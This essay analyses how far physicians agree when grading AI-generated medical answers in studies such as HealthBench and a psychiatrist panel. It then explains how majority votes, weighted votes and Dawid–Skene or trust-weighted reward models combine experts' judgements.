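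Most criteria apply to a single conversation. Physicians agreed that another 34, called consensus criteria, should apply across many conversations, and OpenAI published 60,896 individual marks that 186 doctors gave on these criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the marks in 2026, treating each combination of a conversation, an answer and a criterion as one case. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

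That figure covers only the shared criteria, which made up 6,152 of the 41,180 criteria that *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used to grade Google's AI-written search summaries. Nobody can tell from the published marks how far doctors would agree on the rest.

A split rate of 22.5% sounds low, but the doctors marked 77% of criteria as met. Two doctors with that pass rate would match by luck with probability

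$$p_e = 0.77^2 + 0.23^2 \approx 0.65$$

The doctors actually matched on 77.5% of cases, which gives

$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.775 - 0.646}{1 - 0.646} \approx 0.36$$

This is approximate because it assumes that every doctor has the same pass rate and that two doctors graded every case. The second assumption is nearly true, since 94% of cases had exactly two graders.

A bigger problem is that, with only two graders, nearly every split is one against one. A 22.5% disagreement rate could mean that about 13% of doctors would dissent on every case, because two doctors drawn at random would then split $2 \times 0.13 \times 0.87 \approx 23\%$ of the time. It could equally mean that doctors are evenly divided on 45% of cases and unanimous on the rest. A developer would want to treat these situations very differently, but can't tell them apart from two grades per case.

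Other tests of this kind report better agreement. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, reports a kappa of 0.51 for two physicians who marked the same 911 items. Zheng and colleagues had two groups of Chinese physicians make the same 82,500 decisions about whether answers from 11 AI models met particular criteria. They report agreement as macro-F1, the average of separate accuracy scores for "met" and "not met". The physicians marked about half the criteria as met, so these results correspond to kappas of roughly 0.41 for the model the groups agreed on least and 0.67 for the one they agreed on most.

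*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.81 between each of three physicians and a reference built from the other two, with a fourth physician deciding when those two disagreed. An agreed reference should be easier to match than a single colleague. Agreement was lower, between 0.48 and 0.69, on whether an answer had applied the evidence properly.

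HealthBench's figure is probably lower in part because its shared criteria have to suit many conversations and are therefore general, whereas many of the criteria in *ClinConsensus* name a particular drug, dose or laboratory threshold. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, had five AI models check the 1,135 physician-written criteria in a later OpenAI test, HealthBench Professional. At least three of the five flagged 16% of the criteria as subjective and 11% as combining several requirements, though the models often disagreed about which criteria had these faults. In the original HealthBench data, Borgohain and Mariathas found that doctors disagreed more often on criteria that call for a value judgement. But the criteria's wording and length, together with the length of the answer, explained only about 1% of the disagreement, so better wording would probably help only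 a little.

### What the marks depend on

Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a statistical model with a separate average for each doctor and each criterion. The doctor's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation in marks and the criterion for 15.8%. Neither accounted for the remaining 81.8%.

The 2.4% is level noise, which comes from differences in doctors' general leniency. A doctor who is one standard deviation more lenient than average marks about 7 more criteria in every 100 as met. This effect is small. By comparison, Coussens and Ly found that which doctor a patient saw explained 9.3% of the variation in emergency admissions for chest pain. But a measure of general leniency could miss differences in caution. A cautious doctor would be hard on answers that keep people at home and easy on answers that send them to hospital, and the two would tend to cancel in that doctor's average.

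The 15.8% for the criterion mostly reflects differences in how easy the criteria are to meet, which isn't disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas modelled disagreement between clinicians instead of their marks, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9%.

The 81.8% can include differences in quality between answers as well as disagreement between doctors, because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for the answer being marked. If an AI system writes one poor answer and nine good ones, and every doctor fails the poor one, the difference still counts towards the 81.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas equate this figure with pattern noise plus occasion noise, which comes close to attributing all of it to disagreement between doctors.

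We can use the kappa worked out above to separate the two. For yes-or-no marks, kappa is roughly the share of the variation that two doctors have in common, here about 36%. The criterion accounts for 15.8 percentage points of that, so real differences between answers must account for about 21.

| Source of variation in the marks | Approximate share | Is it disagreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Some criteria are easier to meet | 16% | Mostly not |
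| Some answers are better | 21% | No |
| Some doctors are more lenient | 2% | Yes |
| Doctors react differently to the same case, or waver | 61% | Yes |

Disagreement among the doctors therefore accounts for a little under two-thirds of the variation, less than 81.8% but still most of it.

Nobody knows how much of the 61% would remain if the same doctors graded the same cases again, because no doctor graded a case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas guess that doctors' inconsistency with their own grades could account for 20% to 40% of the residual. They base this on the pathologists who repeated only about half of their own diagnoses of atypia, but diagnosing a borderline slide is a different task from grading an answer against a written criterion.

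When Borgohain and Mariathas let each doctor have a separate standard for each criterion, these standards accounted for roughly 8% of all variation, about half of what had been attributed to the criterion. Doctors therefore seem to have settled readings of particular criteria, such as what counts as an urgent enough referral, and these matter more than their general leniency. This adjustment would shift the estimates in the table by several points but leave the total for disagreement unchanged.

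Very little predicts which cases doctors will disagree about. Among 26 medical specialties, no two differed reliably in how often doctors disagreed. A statistical model that used features such as answer length and criterion wording scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and models given the full text did no better than guessing. An earlier group had reached 0.78 when predicting which eye-screening images specialists would disagree about. A developer who wanted to send only the contentious medical answers to a larger panel would have trouble finding them in advance.

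How often doctors disagreed depended somewhat on the criterion. They split on 30% of cases when judging whether an answer asked for the information it needed, 26% when judging emergency referral, and 19% when judging how it expressed uncertainty. The chest-pain vote falls under emergency referral.

Doctors also agreed more about clearly good or clearly bad answers than about borderline ones. Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge that this is partly arithmetic, since an answer can only have a middling pass rate if doctors split on it. The effect was much smaller, but still present, when they judged an answer's quality from its other marks. Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern. For the three AI models with the best agreement, their two groups of physicians had very poor agreement on only 5% to 7% of cases, compared with 28% or 29% for the two models with the worst. The cases with very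 poor agreement often involved answers that were broadly plausible but left something unstated, such as when to go to hospital or which drugs to avoid.

### Missing context

The strongest clue to why graders disagreed came from a separate exercise in which HealthBench's physicians labelled the questions. They labelled some as missing information that the user could have supplied, and others as complete but without a settled answer in medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas had both labels and grades for 8,526 cases.

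| Type of question | Cases | Doctors split on | Odds of a split, relative to no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing or unclear information | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The 2.55 is an odds ratio. The odds of a split were 28 to 72 (0.39) with missing information and 13.2 to 86.8 (0.15) without uncertainty. The rate of splits slightly more than doubled, from 13.2% to 28%.

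The physicians had already agreed that these questions were medically unsettled, which may explain why ambiguity had no effect on their disagreement. If a person with diabetes asks for the ideal blood pressure target, doctors who favour different targets can still agree that a good answer should mention the conflict between guidelines. The ambiguity label also can't capture questions that some doctors consider open and others consider obvious, and those may be the most contentious. The 1.01 is therefore evidence that doctors can agree on how to mark an answer to a question they all regard as open, not that they agree about medicine.

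The result for missing information is more useful, because someone can supply the missing details, such as those left out of the chest-pain message. However, Borgohain and Mariathas compared different questions; they didn't add the missing details to a question and have doctors mark the answers again. They also report no adjustment for which criteria went with which questions. Criteria about asking for information, where doctors disagree most anyway, may have been used more often with incomplete questions. The labels explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and doctors still disagreed 13% of the time when the question was complete and involved no recognised uncertainty.

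### Three psychiatrists

The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study, who differed sharply over whether an AI answer made its limits clear, also graded seven other qualities. The researchers wrote prompts from imagined users with problems such as depression, psychosis, addiction and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four AI models each answered 90 prompts. After practising together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists separately graded all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on each of the eight qualities.

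| Factor | Average grade, psychiatrist A | B | C | Agreement ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 |
| Practical next steps | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 |
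| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

By a common rule of thumb, an agreement score below 0.40 is poor. The three psychiatrists' grades differed most on answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, where a grade was on average about 0.60 points from the mean of the three. The average distance was 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD, the lowest. Seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm.

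Jafari and colleagues call this a paradox, because one would hope for the most agreement where the stakes are highest. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but only about an eighth of a point. If nearly all the ADHD answers were harmless, the psychiatrists would have given them similar grades near the top of the scale, which could explain the gap.

In interviews afterwards, the three psychiatrists each described a different outlook. Psychiatrist A put safety first and began by asking of each answer, "could this hurt someone?" Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would go on to get help, and worried about a safe answer "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". Psychiatrist C stressed culture and circumstances, since an answer that suits one community could be wrong for another. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent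 clinical philosophies and that more training wouldn't remove it. They also conclude that an average of the three grades represents nobody's view.

Some of the disagreement is just strictness, which the agreement ICC counts and the consistency ICC leaves out. If $s$ is the share of the variance that comes from constant differences in strictness, removing those differences gives

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}}}{1 - s}$$

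On boundaries, C's average was 1.7 points below A's. The published averages and spreads imply that differences in strictness made up between half and three-quarters of the variance on this factor. The consistency ICC would then be between about 0.17 and 0.35, instead of 0.087, so the most alarming number in the study largely reflects how severely C graded.

But differences in strictness can't account for the low agreement in general. On active listening, the three averages were close together, and these differences made up less than a tenth of the variance. Removing them would raise the ICC from 0.295 to at most 0.33. B and C had almost the same average for correctness, yet the ICC was only 0.204. Even after allowing for strictness, these psychiatrists had quite different ideas about which answers were better.

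Training a reward model on the psychiatrists' choices between answers would avoid the differences in strictness, because a psychiatrist's strictness affects both answers equally. But C gave 92% of the answers a 2 on boundaries, so in about 85% of randomly chosen pairs, C would have given both answers a 2. If forced to choose between them, C would have had to decide on some other basis, and the reward model would have learned that instead.

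The paper describes the scale for the two harm factors in two opposite ways. In the main results, Jafari and colleagues write that higher scores mean more potential harm, and they infer from C's high scores that C saw the answers as both more harmful and less therapeutic than the others did. But on the scale in their appendix, 5 means "No foreseeable harm" and 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely. The appendix must be right, since the psychiatrists saw these descriptions on screen while they graded. If higher scores did mean more harm, all three psychiatrists would have judged typical answers from leading AI models to be close to lethal, which would be bizarre.

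C therefore saw the least harm in the answers and B saw the most. C was also the strictest grader on empathy and boundaries, so no single correction for strictness would fit C's grades. The harm grades are also weaker evidence that the grades follow the clinicians' outlooks, because A put safety first but graded harm less strictly than B.

The interviews are most convincing where a psychiatrist stated a specific rule and the grades followed it, as with C's insistence that an AI system should say outright that it isn't a professional. They explain the other grades less convincingly because they took place after the grading, when people tend to make sense of what they have already done. There was also only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so the effect of the outlook can't be separated from that of the person. Each psychiatrist graded each answer only once, so some of the disagreement may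 come from inconsistent grading rather than from philosophy.

### Why the studies seem to clash

Which doctor did the grading hardly mattered in HealthBench, but among the psychiatrists it mattered more than anything else on some factors. Part of this apparent contradiction comes from comparing the wrong numbers.

HealthBench's 2.4% is the share of variation due to differences in doctors' leniency. A low value therefore means that doctors are similarly lenient, whereas a low ICC, such as 0.087, means that their grades agree little. Borgohain and Mariathas do not keep the two measures separate when they contrast their 2.4% with an ICC of 0.43 that another group found among clinicians who used graded scales.

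The psychiatrists' ICC is best compared with HealthBench's kappa of 0.36, because kappa and the agreement ICC are nearly the same for yes-or-no marks. Jafari and colleagues found an ICC of 0.269 when they pooled all eight factors. Both numbers are somewhat higher because some criteria or factors attract higher marks than others. For a typical single criterion, HealthBench's kappa would be between 0.25 and 0.3, which is at the top of the psychiatrists' range for single factors. Overall agreement was therefore fairly similar in the two studies, but they differed in how much of the disagreement came from some graders being stricter than others.

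The type of scale is probably one reason agreement varies. When doctors can only answer yes or no, a slightly stricter doctor changes the mark only for answers near the borderline. On a five-point scale, the same doctor can mark every answer a point lower. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians had average kappas between 0.56 and 0.66 when they judged whether AI answers were correct, but a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.21 when they rated the questions' difficulty on a numerical scale. Difficulty is also a vaguer idea than correctness, so the type of scale can't explain the whole gap.

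The number of raters also matters. A few unusual doctors among 186 barely affect the total, and when Borgohain and Mariathas removed seven outliers' votes, the split rate fell by just 0.06 percentage points. C was one of only three raters on the psychiatrists' panel, so C's ratings had much more influence on the result. Three people are too few to estimate how much psychiatrists in general vary in strictness, and a different three might have produced a boundaries ICC several times higher. Mental health also lacks the tests and scans that settle many disagreements elsewhere in medicine.

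Correcting for leniency would achieve very little on a panel like HealthBench's, but some doctors may still deserve more weight than others. Suppose one doctor reads every answer carefully and marks 77% of criteria as met, while another marks 77% as met at random. They are equally lenient, so they would add nothing to the 2.4%, yet the careful doctor should get all the weight. A developer would need repeated marks or cases with known answers to tell them apart, and HealthBench's published marks include neither. Borgohain and Mariathas also found no sign that doctors disagree less when marking within their own specialty, but they had to guess each doctor's specialty from the cases that doctor had marked, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

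With a panel of three, the result can depend on how much weight each clinician's scores get. If answers need at least a 3 on boundaries to reach users, the average answer passes on A's or B's scores but fails on C's. With equal weights it scores 3.16 and just passes, though nobody chose that standard. Giving C more weight would in effect add a rule that AI systems should state plainly what they are. A developer might well want that rule, but writing it down as a criterion would be clearer than hiding it in the weights.

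### Scores and comparisons from the same doctors

In the Swiss study *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, Burn, Zwick and colleagues (2026) show how much agreement remains when the same doctors' grades are turned into comparisons. They used five set-ups of AI models to write notes for 30 hospital stays, producing 150 notes. The patients had come in for planned chemotherapy, heart problems or back pain. Nine physicians rated every note from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and freedom from invented facts. Unlike HealthBench's doctors, they could check each note against the patient's records, so missing context should have been less of a problem.

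Krippendorff's alpha was still only 0.33. When Burn and colleagues looked instead at which of two notes each physician favoured, pairs of physicians agreed between 62% and 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. To get a feel for these numbers, suppose that every pair of notes is equally hard to judge and that each physician picks the generally favoured note with probability $p$. Two physicians then agree with probability

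$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

Agreement of 62% gives $p \approx 0.75$, and 74% gives $p \approx 0.85$, so each physician would side with the general opinion about four times out of five. Their votes are a usable signal for a reward model, though any single vote is unreliable.

Burn and colleagues also report a Kendall's W of 0.009, which measures how closely several judges' rankings match on a scale from 0 to 1. Taken literally, this value would mean that the physicians' rankings were on average slightly opposed. That is hard to reconcile with pairs of physicians agreeing at least 62% of the time, so W was probably calculated on something other than the rankings of the notes.

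Averaging helps a good deal. If the reliability of one rater is $\rho$, a standard formula puts the reliability of the average of $k$ raters at

$$\frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With nine physicians and $\rho = 0.33$, the formula gives about 0.81. Burn and colleagues could therefore tell the set-ups apart, with median totals of 33 out of 45 for the best and 28 for the worst, even though the physicians often disagreed about individual notes. For HealthBench, which usually has two doctors and $\rho = 0.36$, the formula gives only 0.53. But it describes how closely one panel's average would match that of another panel from the same pool, so fifty doctors from Stowe would score very well even if doctors elsewhere disagreed with them.

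### Preferred answers and safe answers

When a doctor prefers one answer to another, the choice alone doesn't show why, and adding more raters doesn't solve this. MOOVE, an online platform run from the Swiss university EPFL, collects data that help explain such choices. Clinicians see two AI answers without knowing which models wrote them, choose the better one, and rate both from −2 to +2 on qualities such as accuracy and harmlessness. A rating of −1 or −2 means a clinically meaningful fault.

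Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues analysed 18,685 comparisons by 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries in *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, and found that models which clinicians often preferred could still have high rates of unsafe or inaccurate answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a later and larger version by the same group, covers 26,804 comparisons and reaches the same conclusion. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, received failing grades for harmlessness in 18.0% of its ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

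These rankings are weaker evidence than they look, because the models didn't all answer the same cases. Some had to interpret images of heart tracings, on which 87% of answers failed for accuracy, while others handled only text. In its chart, the group also reports a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, but the figures in its table for 12 models give about −0.06. That would mean the two are unrelated, which still fits the group's argument that preference is a poor guide to safety, but the mix of cases could have hidden a real relationship.

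The individual votes are more informative because in each one the same clinician judged two answers to the same case. Elhassan and colleagues had complete ratings of both answers for 5,168 comparisons.

| The clinician's chosen answer was rated | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the rejected one | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| The same | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Worse | 4.0% | 2.1% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that in 46% of votes the chosen answer was no safer than the rejected one, but nearly all of those were ties, and it is reasonable to choose the clearer of two equally safe answers. When clinicians rated one answer as safer, they voted for it 93% of the time, and when they rated one as more accurate, they voted for it 97% of the time. These percentages are probably a little too high, because clinicians gave the ratings and the vote together and may have adjusted one to fit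 the other.

Developers should worry about the ties. In about a fifth of all votes, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the safety-related qualities, so something else must have decided the vote. Elhassan and colleagues found that length, clarity and completeness together predicted votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did, and that winning answers tended to be longer. They call these surface features, but completeness can affect safety, because a chest-pain answer that leaves out the warning signs is dangerous. Length alone doesn't make an answer medically better, and a reward model trained only on votes can't separate answers that won because they were safer from those that won because they were longer.

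As a remedy, Elhassan and colleagues reverse any vote in which the clinician rated the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy, then refit the Bradley–Terry model. Judging by the table, this would change at most about 6% of the votes and leave every tie unchanged. To teach a reward model about safety, a developer would do better to train it on the safety ratings directly and use the votes only to choose between answers that clinicians rated as equally safe.

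## When a majority vote finds the right answer

A majority vote among several doctors can be right more often than any one of them, but only under conditions that a medical panel may not meet. These conditions are easiest to see when a question has a correct answer, such as whether a patient with chest tightness has heart disease.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved the first theorem about when a majority vote finds the right answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. Each judge picks the correct one with the same probability $p$, which is above one half, and the judges make their mistakes independently. If the number of judges is kept odd to avoid ties, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100% as the panel grows.

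If three doctors are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

A majority of three doctors is therefore right 78.4% of the time, and the same calculation gives about 92% for eleven. The theorem also implies that adding doctors makes the majority less accurate when each doctor is right less than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of eleven only 25%.

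We can also ask how far to trust a particular vote. If A and B were equally likely to be correct beforehand, each vote for A multiplies the odds in its favour by $0.7/0.3$, and each vote for B divides them by the same amount. Seven votes to three give

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{7-3} \approx 30$$

or odds of 30 to 1, which is a 97% chance that A is correct. Only the margin of four votes matters, so five to one would be equally convincing. The Bradley–Terry score gap depends on the share of votes instead, and is 0.85 for seven to three but 1.61 for five to one. A reward model's score gap therefore measures how popular an answer is with the judges, which isn't the same as how likely it is to be correct.

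The 97% figure would be wrong if one answer were much more likely from the start. Suppose the doctors vote on whether the patient is in immediate danger, that 1 in 50 such patients is, and that each doctor judges 70% of endangered patients and 70% of safe ones correctly. Seven votes to three for "in danger" raise the odds of danger from 1:49 to about 30:49, a probability of 38%, so the majority is probably wrong. But a 38% chance is still a good reason to go to hospital, because missing a heart attack is much worse than a wasted trip.

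### Shared training

Condorcet's theorem depends heavily on the judges making their mistakes independently, which secret voting doesn't guarantee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that judges who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts and methods, or worked in the same noisy room. The ten doctors who read the chest-pain message all lack the same details about the patient, and many learned from the same textbooks.

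Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. When $n$ equally skilled judges' scores are averaged, the average is as precise as one from this many independent judges:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.3$, eleven judges are worth $11/4 = 2.75$ independent ones. Fifty are worth 3.2, and adding more can never raise the figure above $1/0.3$, or about 3.3.

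Recruiting judges who make different mistakes helps more than recruiting judges who make similar ones. Ten doctors from one town, whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, are equivalent to about 2.7 independent doctors. Five from that town and five from another are equivalent to about 4.5 if the two towns' errors are unrelated.

The formula applies to averages. For a majority vote, how much correlated errors reduce accuracy depends on why they are correlated, as the table shows for judges who are each right 70% of the time. The correlation between two judges is about 0.3 in both the second and third rows, but for different reasons. In the second row, all the judges repeat the same textbook rule in 30% of cases, and the rule is right 70% of the time. In the third row, a fifth of the cases are misleading, and each judge gets only 20% of those right but about 82.5% of the rest.

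| Pattern of errors | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Limit for a huge panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 78.4% | 92.2% | 100% |
| Judges sometimes repeat one shared rule | 75.9% | 85.5% | 91% |
| Some cases mislead most judges | 75.6% | 79.8% | 80% |

In the third row, eleven judges do about as well as three independent ones, and adding a thousand more would improve accuracy by almost nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, as a panel grows, its accuracy approaches the share of cases in which the shared evidence favors the right answer, plus half the share in which it favors neither answer.

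This also means that Condorcet's two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. Judges' errors may well be independent within a group of very similar cases, because the grouping already accounts for what the cases share. But some groups will consist of misleading cases, on which the typical judge does worse than chance.

A developer can't measure the correlation between doctors' errors without knowing which votes were errors. High agreement on a panel could therefore mean either that the doctors are skilled or that they make the same mistakes.

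### Judges of unequal skill

Suppose Dr Kim is right 90% of the time, while Dr Lopez and Dr Moss are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right, if Kim and exactly one colleague are right, or if Lopez and Moss are right without Kim:

$$0.324 + 0.432 + 0.036 = 0.792$$

A majority vote is therefore right 79.2% of the time, and a developer who ignored Lopez and Moss and copied Kim would do better, at 90%.

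The best way to combine the votes follows from the same calculation of odds. A vote for A from a judge who is right with probability $p$ multiplies the odds in favour of A by $p/(1-p)$. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each judge's vote should count with a weight of

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A weighted vote adds up the weights on each side and chooses the side with the larger total. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) studied how people with the same goal but different abilities should decide. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy* (Shapley and Grofman) proved that these weights give the group its best chance of being right when the judgements are independent and the two answers are equally likely beforehand. If one answer is more likely beforehand, the logarithm of its prior odds is added to its total.

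| Chance of being right | Weight |
|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

Kim's weight of 2.20 exceeds Lopez and Moss's combined 0.81, so the optimal rule is to follow Kim every time. Overruling Kim would take six doctors of Lopez's ability, all voting the same way. A judge who is right only 30% of the time gets a negative weight, because the opposite of that judge's vote is right 70% of the time.

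When three judges are each right more than half the time, the best rule is either to follow the most accurate judge or to take the majority vote. If two of them are right 60% of the time, the third should decide alone only if he or she is right more than 69% of the time. A plain majority vote therefore loses no accuracy on a panel of doctors with similar skill.

These weights are only as good as the estimates of skill. Berend and Sapir, in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*, call it very restrictive to assume that anyone knows each judge's competence in full. For highly accurate judges, a small error in the estimate can change the weight a lot. Mistaking a doctor who is right 90% of the time for one who is right 99% of the time doubles that doctor's weight, and a doctor with no recorded mistakes gets an infinite one. The formula also ignores correlation between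 judges, so two doctors who always give the same answer each get a full weight when they should share one.

### Estimating skill without known answers

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate doctors' skill without giving them test questions with known answers. They estimated how often each clinician made each kind of mistake, even though the patients' true condition was unknown.

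Their method can work because skilled judges agree with each other more than unskilled ones do. If two doctors' errors are independent, and errors are equally likely in both directions, the doctors agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. Their rate of agreement $a_{12}$ then satisfies

$$2a_{12} - 1 = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1)$$

Kim agrees with Lopez 58% of the time and with Moss 58% of the time, while Lopez and Moss agree with each other 52% of the time. Someone who knew only these three figures could solve for Kim's accuracy:

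$$(2p_{\text{Kim}} - 1)^2 = \frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{0.04} = 0.64, \qquad p_{\text{Kim}} = 0.9$$

Real data have more categories, more judges and gaps, so Dawid and Skene used a procedure that improves its guesses in rounds:

1. Start with provisional answers, such as the majority's answer for each case.
2. Treat those answers as correct, and count how often each judge gives each rating to each kind of case. This gives every judge a table of error rates. Count how common each kind of case is as well.
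3. Use the error rates to work out afresh how likely each answer is for each case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting each case by the new probabilities, until the figures stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that a case belongs to category $k$ is

$$P(k) = \frac{\pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_j}}{\sum_m \pi_m \prod_j \theta_{j,m,y_j}}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is how common category $k$ is, and $\theta_{j,k,y_j}$ is the chance that judge $j$ gives the rating $y_j$ to a case that truly belongs to $k$. When there are two equally common categories and errors are equally likely in both directions, this is the same as adding up the logarithmic weights.

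With very many cases rated by Kim, Lopez and Moss, the procedure would run as follows.

| Round | Estimated accuracy of Kim | Of Lopez and of Moss | Chance that Kim is right when outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 76% | 31% |
| 3 | 77% | 67% | 45% |
| 6 | 77% | 64% | 51% |
| Final | 90% | 60% | 80% |

At first the procedure follows the majority, so it underrates Kim, who is often outvoted. By the sixth round it narrowly favours Kim against the other two. It eventually finds the true figures, and Dawid and Skene call it "slow but sure".

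They illustrated it with five anaesthetists who assessed 45 patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, using a standard form for each patient. One of the five rated every form three times, several weeks apart. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, analysed the same data with a newer version of the method. They estimated that when a patient truly belonged in category 1, the anaesthetist who rated the forms three times chose the correct category 86% of the time and category 2 another 10% of the time. Across all five anaesthetists, most errors were of one point.

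For 40 of the 45 patients, the model left almost no doubt about the category. One of the others had a 60% chance of being in category 2 and a 40% chance of being in category 1, which gives a developer more information than a majority label alone. But the model must estimate 63 quantities from 315 ratings, and the original algorithm tends to set some error rates to exactly 0 or 1, as if a certain mistake could never happen. Pullin and colleagues avoid this by starting from a mild assumption that raters are right about 60% of the time and reporting a range for each estimate.

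Separate error rates for each category are useful when judges favour different categories. Pullin and colleagues also analysed X-ray readings by five dentists. All five called 1,880 teeth healthy, and only the fifth dentist saw decay in another 789. By the model's estimates, this dentist was better at spotting decay than at recognising healthy teeth, while the other four were better at recognising healthy teeth. A lone vote for "healthy" from the fifth dentist should therefore count for more than a lone vote for "decay".

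### When a shared error looks like skill

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that, once the true category is fixed, the judges' mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that Lopez and Moss trained at the same hospital and learned the same mistaken rule. Each is still right 60% of the time, but they now agree with each other 90% of the time. Both still agree with Kim 58% of the time. The same equations now give

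$$(2p_{\text{Kim}} - 1)^2 = \frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{0.80} = 0.032, \qquad p_{\text{Kim}} \approx 0.59$$

and about 0.95 for Lopez and for Moss. The method has mistaken the best doctor for the worst. When Lopez and Moss agree with each other against Kim, it is more than 99% confident that they are right, although they are right only 15% of the time. Its combined answers are right 64% of the time, and Kim alone would have been right 90% of the time.

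More votes wouldn't help. If both answers are equally common and errors are equally likely in both directions, these votes look exactly like those of two excellent doctors and one poor one who all err independently. To tell the two situations apart, a developer needs other information, such as a few cases with known outcomes or the knowledge that Lopez and Moss trained together. The dentists' readings are ambiguous in a similar way, because the fifth dentist may see early decay that the other four learned to ignore.

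Hard cases can also lead judges who have nothing in common to make the same errors. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, argue that the Dawid–Skene model doesn't fit the patterns in real ratings and so biases any model trained on its output. They add terms for how difficult each item is, how well it separates good raters from bad ones, and how easy it is to guess. These terms should keep the model from rating a doctor as less accurate for missing something that nearly everyone misses. But if most doctors confidently choose the same wrong answer, the case will look easy.

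Recent methods build the same idea into the reward model. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each expert $k$ a trust value $\alpha_k$ inside the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(\text{expert } k \text{ prefers } A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_k (r_A - r_B)}}$$

With a score gap of 0.85, an expert with a trust value of 1 would choose A 70% of the time, one with a value of 2 would do so 85% of the time, and one with a value of 0 would choose at random. An expert with a value of −1 would choose A 30% of the time, so the model learns from that expert's votes in reverse. The method learns the scores and trust values together, and the experts don't need to have judged the same answers.

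However, reversing all the scores and all the trust values leaves every predicted vote unchanged, so we can't tell from the votes alone which version is right. Hosseini and colleagues start with equal trust in everyone, which lets the larger camp set the direction. In their simulations, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable experts were in the majority. They tested it on simulated robots with artificial experts, some of whom deliberately gave wrong answers. In medicine, though, experts who consistently oppose the majority may be right. If three doctors consistently voted against routine hospital referrals for good reasons, the model could treat their votes as evidence in favour of referral.

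### Votes about values

When doctors disagree about how much fear and expense a small risk justifies, there may be no correct answer for a majority to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that jury theorems need a fact, independent of the vote, that makes one option correct. Philosophers dispute whether moral questions have such facts. But often the problem is that the question is ambiguous, as when voters haven't been told whether to choose the candidate who would serve the public best or the one who would please the most people. Doctors asked "Which answer is better?" face a similar choice between what is medically safest and what this patient would want.

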